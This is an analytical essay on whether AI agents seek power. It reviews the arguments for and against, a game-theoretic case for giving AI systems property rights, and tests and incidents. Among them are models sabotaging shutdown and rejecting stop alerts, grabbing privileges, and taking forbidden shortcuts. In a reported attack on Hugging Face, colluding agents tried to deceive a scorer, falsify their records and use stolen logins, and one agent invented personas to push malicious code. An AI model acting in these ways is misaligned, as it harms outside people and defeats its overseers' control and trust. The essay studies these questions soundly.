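Rosa wants a good conference, but she also wants to sleep, see her brother and be seen as honest. She may lose interest in bees next year. If the conference goes well, she may be satisfied and not want another. She is uncertain about her own future, so she has a reason to keep some of the money, as did the young woman who might have become a doctor, a farmer or a monk.

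An artificial agent's aims come from its training and from the instructions of the firm that uses it. If the firm gives it a different task tomorrow, it will probably switch to that task. Because the firm may change its mind, the firm, rather than the agent, has a reason to keep its options open. An agent that cared only about its current instruction would have no use for savings after carrying it out.

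But training can leave more lasting tendencies, as it did in the agent that collected keys for their own sake. Salib and Goldstein describe another agent that learned to pick up shields against monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters.

Researchers disagree about whether such tendencies amount to goals. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, and that it can switch characters as a conversation develops. On that view, an agent that talks about protecting itself may only be continuing the kind of story in which machines protect themselves. By contrast, *Utility Engineering* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger language models make choices that are more consistent with one another, as they would if the models had something like a utility function. But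 consistent answers to questions about outcomes don't show that a model would work towards those outcomes for months.

Salib and Goldstein think the law can influence any system that responds to incentives as though it had goals, whatever happens inside it. This seems right, provided the behaviour is stable. A promise of money next month gives an agent no incentive if its next set of instructions leaves it indifferent to money.

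### Does seeking power take an evolved drive?

The main argument for applying Hobbes's list to machines is that a thing's usefulness doesn't depend on what its user is made of. A key opens a door whether a hand or a metal gripper turns it. Similarly, if $10,000 helps a person organise a conference, it should help an artificial agent do the same.

Keys and electricity carry over to artificial agents as sources of power. Money, friends and a good name carry over less well, because they work only when other people respond to them in certain ways, and people may respond differently to a machine than to a person with the same skill and the same plan. A caterer taking an order, for example, cares about whom he can sue, not what the agent is made of.

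Other writers accept that power would be useful to machines but doubt that machines would want it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. Human intelligence comes with a desire to dominate rivals and accumulate resources because it evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. People could design a highly intelligent system without that desire. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019).

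The argument that machines lack a drive to dominate is a good reply to anyone who expects them to enjoy ruling, but it applies only to what Kavka calls dominators. His moderates need no such drive, only something to protect and a reason to think it is in danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in an online debate with LeCun in 2019. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that this reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that designers can add further goals to rule out harmful ways of fetching it.

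LeCun's first answer is right about tasks that end, such as a conference, but it doesn't help with tasks that never end. His second may also be right, but it depends on how well designers do their work, so a machine's lack of an evolutionary past isn't enough to establish it. Something like selection may also act on machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that hand more decisions to AI systems to outcompete firms that keep strict human oversight. If so, the systems that spread will tend to be those that work well with a lot of authority, even though no designer built them to seek it.

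### Power that nobody sought

Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems could end up with most of the influence over society without any of them pursuing it. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even autocrats have to keep enough of them content.

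If AI systems do most paid work more cheaply than people, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what firms produce. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that have grown rich by replacing workers can then spend money to change laws and opinions in their favour. All of this can happen without anyone making a foolish or malicious decision.

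Something similar could happen to Rosa. The university lets an agent allocate its halls to save Lena time, and the events firm lets its own agent apply for them. After a few years the two agents settle most bookings between themselves in seconds, on terms that suit both sides. Rosa still has $10,000 and knows Lena, but Lena no longer decides who gets the halls. Knowing her no longer helps Rosa, although neither agent tried to weaken Rosa's position.

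The power that Rosa and Lena have lost may not have passed to the agents. If the university and the firm could change the terms whenever they liked, they still hold that power. Kulveit and colleagues allow that a small group of people might end up with it, but they think AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee. In that case, the owners' power would be mainly formal. In Morriss's terms, they would have the ability to overrule their agents but not the ableness.

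This argument doesn't depend on most of the premises of the convergence argument. It would work even if no AI system had lasting goals, and Kulveit and colleagues say that making each system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent the outcome. But it does require AI to become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and people to fail to stop the process even though they can watch it happening. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume that AI goes on advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption needs a defence, because a society in which most people had become poor and angry might not go on building data centres peacefully. The steady share of income going to labour shows how much institutions have depended on people, but it also means that nobody has yet observed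 what happens when they don't.

### Would property rights make agents safer?

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law's refusal to let AI systems own anything gives them a reason to fight. They model the relation between people and capable AI systems whose goals conflict as a game with these payoffs:

| | AI systems attack | AI systems leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI systems 0 |
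| **People leave AI systems alone** | People 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other attacks, attacking back gets 1,000 instead of nothing, and if the other is peaceful, attacking gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Threatening to punish AI systems wouldn't help, because they already expect people to switch them off.

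A right not to be deleted would not reliably do so either. In this model, such a right transfers some of the gains from people to AI systems. The AI systems would need more than 1,000 to do better by obeying than by rebelling, and people would need to keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the systems to leaving them alone. Both are possible with 5,000 to divide, but if the total were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides.

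Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Humans and AI systems could then both gain from trade. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, more than either would have gained from a successful attack.

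That figure ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more deals were needed. This isn't always true with a constant discount rate, because even an endless series of deals then has a finite value, which reaches 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal. That allows a discount of about 20% a year with one deal a day, but only about 3% with one deal a week. A chance of being replaced has the same effect, so an agent that expected its developer to replace it within a year would do better to attack, even with daily deals, unless it cared about its successor or its new rights protected it. Larger deals or a less profitable attack would make peace easier to sustain. The argument therefore depends on how secure an agent's existence is as well as on whether it can own things.

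Even when trade is worth more, a side that expects the other to attack should still attack first, so peace is not the only stable outcome. If lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below about 83%. If trade is worth only 5,500, the chance has to be below a third. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people should grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, because people would be giving something up, which would make it a credible sign that they intend to trade.

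The proposal would let the agent in the events firm save what it earned, buy computing time for a later project and sue the caterer. It would then have a reason to want courts to work and its customers to stay alive, but also much more reason to want money. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and suggest attaching duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or political influence and on improving the system's own capabilities without human oversight. They propose penalties that reflect how much a violation would help an AI system escape control, even if no one has yet been harmed.

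They also argue that people would still have something to sell to much more capable systems, just as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. This fails if people use up resources, such as energy, that are worth more to the systems than what people can sell them. An agent close to the absolute power that Tarsney describes would gain little from trade and risk little by fighting, so owning property would give it no reason to keep the peace.

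## Tests and incidents: what AI agents acquire when they pursue a task

Salib and Goldstein's game concerns AI systems that could plausibly overcome people, and nobody has been able to study such systems yet. Today's agents are much less capable, but researchers can give them a task, put useful things within reach and record what they take.

The fact that an agent took a resource doesn't by itself show why it wanted it. Suppose the events firm's agent can't afford the deposit on Lena's hall and takes money from another department's budget without permission. Money is useful for almost anything, but the agent may have wanted it only for the hall. If it kept taking money after booking the hall, that would suggest it wanted money for whatever might come up later. *Human Values Matter* (2026), which studies simulated communities of AI agents, similarly treats an agent that attacks another to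 get enough to survive as preserving itself, and one that attacks when it already has plenty as seeking power.

### From adventure games to training stages

In 2023 Alexander Pan and colleagues tested agents on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which they labelled choices for harm, deceit and power gained. They found some tension between scoring points and behaving well, and they could reduce the harm by steering the agents differently. But the games are stories, so an agent might seek power because power helped it reach its goal or because characters in such stories often do.

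Later tests put agents in charge of real software. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models simple maths problems and then told them that their computer was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports that follow-up work traced much of this to ambiguous instructions, which may not have made clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that models from different companies resisted at different rates, and attributes this to the companies' training choices rather than to language models as such.

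If seeking power helps an agent earn rewards, one might expect training by reward to teach the agent to seek power. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a language model whose developers published copies saved during training. The developers first trained it to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check, as in maths and coding. Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 copies the same 76 prompts about topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each reply contained reasoning in favour of an instrumental goal.

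The share of such replies was 25% after imitation, 38% after preference training and 46% early in reinforcement learning, but 12% at the end. Compared with the copy trained only by imitation, the final model stopped giving such replies to 13 prompts and started giving them to 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36% to 22%.

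These figures count against the idea that training by reward steadily makes a model more inclined to seek power. They are less reliable than they look, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of replies on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off replies after 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Models often write longer reasoning as such training continues, so some later replies may have ended before the model reached a plan. Power also doesn't help with solving equations, so training on tasks where it does help might have a different effect.

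### Taking more than the job needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested models for power-seeking. Each model looked after an isolated computer and worked through ten maintenance tasks in a row. An action counted as power-seeking only if it went beyond what the task required. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself permanent control of the machine.

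Seven models completed 2,800 tasks. An AI judge flagged 51 of them, and human reviewers upheld 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had cleared, so the judge may have missed some cases. It did flag all 40 runs in which Azarm and colleagues had told a model to grab privileges and resist termination.

Some of the cases counted as power-seeking were probably mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6%, partly because it could see the names of later tasks and began working on them without instructions. Warning models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tests didn't raise the average rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with only the warning and 2% without it. Under that threat, Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier work, and wrote openly that it was trying to get above the required score. This was a kind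 of self-preservation through doing more of the assigned job.

Azarm and colleagues also sent models a security alert ordering them to abandon a task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The refusals are weak evidence that the models were protecting their goals. Opus wrote that the alert was probably a trick, because it came through the channel for users' messages and contained a code that an attacker could have copied. The researchers had no way to send Claude models an order mid-task through the more trusted channel. The refusals are still a problem for anyone who needs to stop an agent quickly.

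### When the honest route is blocked

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of computing credits, and the agent can ask for more or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another task, the agent can interfere with the controls that are due to shut down its machine.

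They ran each task under eight conditions. The table shows how often models took the shortcut in 210 attempts per condition. These frequencies are calculated from the reported total and differences.

| Condition | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|
| **Forbidden, approved route open** | 4 |
| **The same, but with monitoring** | 6 |
| **The same, but with vague rules** | 14 |
| **The same, but with critical stakes** | 4 |
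| **The same, but with critical and existential stakes** | 3 |
| **Permitted and useful for the task** | 17 |
| **Permitted but useless for the task** | 1 |
| **Forbidden, approved route blocked** | 37 |

Telling models that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the approved route raised the rate of shortcuts from 2% to 18%. In 74 of the 83 cases where the records suggest the shortcut was aimed at the task, the model had tried the approved route first. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. When GPT-5.5 couldn't cover the shortfall in credits by approved means, it reported the problem and left the task unfinished.

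The most informative comparison is between the two conditions that permitted the shortcut. An agent that wanted extra credits or a longer-lived machine for general purposes could have taken them in both. Models did so 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, which suggests that they mostly took resources for the task itself. But the tasks were short, and the agents had little reason to save resources because they had nothing to do afterwards.

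### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their hacking skills. Each had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by using one specified weakness. The test's creators estimate that this was impossible for 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

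The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the answers to their tasks using a method the test didn't allow. They wrote that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

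| What the agents obtained | What they wanted it for | Useful for other goals? |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers to their own tasks** | A passing score | Hardly |
| **Details of the scoring process** | Getting the answers accepted | Hardly |
| **A way to exchange messages** | Sharing work on the scorer | Yes |
| **Internet access and other people's logins** | Searching for clues about the scorer | Yes |
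| **A way to falsify parts of their own records** | Making answers look properly earned | Yes, wherever someone checks the records |

METR had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or logins more broadly, with some agents having several motives. METR's staff had no time to check the classifications carefully, and about 5% of the attackers ran on the same model as the classifiers.

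Some agents carried out experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. A simple account of self-preservation would not predict this. One agent with a large budget left wrote that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero, so the sacrifice was "rational". Others passed on their notes as their time ran out. METR reports that an OpenAI researcher said training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain the behaviour, but investigating how it arose was not part of METR's task.

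The attack also shows why tests of single agents may not predict what groups can do. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into some system. Among 1,200 such agents, about one would get in on average, and there is about a 70% chance that at least one would. If the agents share discoveries, the rest can then follow. At Hugging Face, participation among agents using the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way to read private files.

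### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

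In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's human maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Hobbes counted even a false reputation as power if others defer to it, and the agent was trying to create such a reputation. Another agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

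False identities and spare accounts could serve many purposes, but AISI thinks the agents acted to solve the exercise. It says some prompts were set up wrongly, which led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. It also says nobody had told the agents not to deceive people online. However, an agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to succeed within the rules. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed the exercise was fictional.

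### Competing explanations

Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' products. That is hard to reconcile with the account from AISI, which is outside the industry and admits failures in its own monitoring. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. A stronger complaint, from a reader in the online discussion of METR's findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, is that OpenAI imposed very restrictive terms. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where it noted otherwise.

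At OpenAI's request, METR considered whether the test itself had contributed to the attack and concluded that it had, because impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. This fits the effect of blocked routes in the office tasks. The attack is still a concern because people outside laboratories also set impossible tasks by mistake. One of the investigators calls it "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

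Confusion over instructions explains the rejected security alerts and probably many of the 2025 refusals to shut down, and it may have contributed to what AISI saw. It explains much less of the Hugging Face incident, where many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part in the attack.

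The agents might also have been imitating stories about AI, since their messages about a "collective" and "permadeath" sound like science fiction or a computer game. If imitation were the main cause, a more dramatic story should change what agents do even when the incentives stay the same. In the office tasks, agents responded strongly to how useful the shortcut was and hardly at all to talk of existential stakes. But ordinary office work gives a model few cues for that kind of story, so imitation could still have shaped how the agents at Hugging Face behaved once they found each other.

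Pursuit of a score fits the evidence best, though for many agents this must include other agents' scores as well as their own. This explanation is also compatible with the convergence argument, which predicts that an agent with a narrow goal will gather general-purpose means when they help. The young woman choosing between medicine, a farm and the monastery kept her savings because she didn't know what she would want. The agents at Hugging Face had a goal but didn't know how to reach it, which also gave them a reason to collect anything that might prove useful. The agent that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that other agents' records might contain something new, without knowing what.

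It is still uncertain whether agents would collect such things when no task called for them. The single useless shortcut in 210 attempts and the low rates in *SysAdmin*, where models had further tasks ahead of them, suggest that they seldom would. But the agents in the incidents included newer models, and they had much more time and many collaborators. Near the end of the period METR studied, agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR doesn't know whether they used it or for what.

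A simple change to the July test would have helped show why the agents collected logins. If OpenAI had told them on the second day that it would accept the answers they already had, agents pursuing only a high score should have submitted those answers and stopped. If any had kept collecting logins, that behavior would have needed another explanation. Researchers could also leave spare credentials within reach during a run lasting weeks and see whether agents take them. The rules would clearly forbid taking the credentials, and the agents would have no current use for them.

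The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether agents would have gone further under other conditions. If training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, they might keep doing so out of habit even when it no longer helps, like the agent that went on collecting shields in a world without monsters.

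None of this work tests whether agents with different final goals acquire the same means, as Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge of their own study. The agents' tasks varied, but success nearly always meant finishing a job or passing a test. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise similar agents to pursue different goals, including some that are easy to satisfy, and compare what they acquire.
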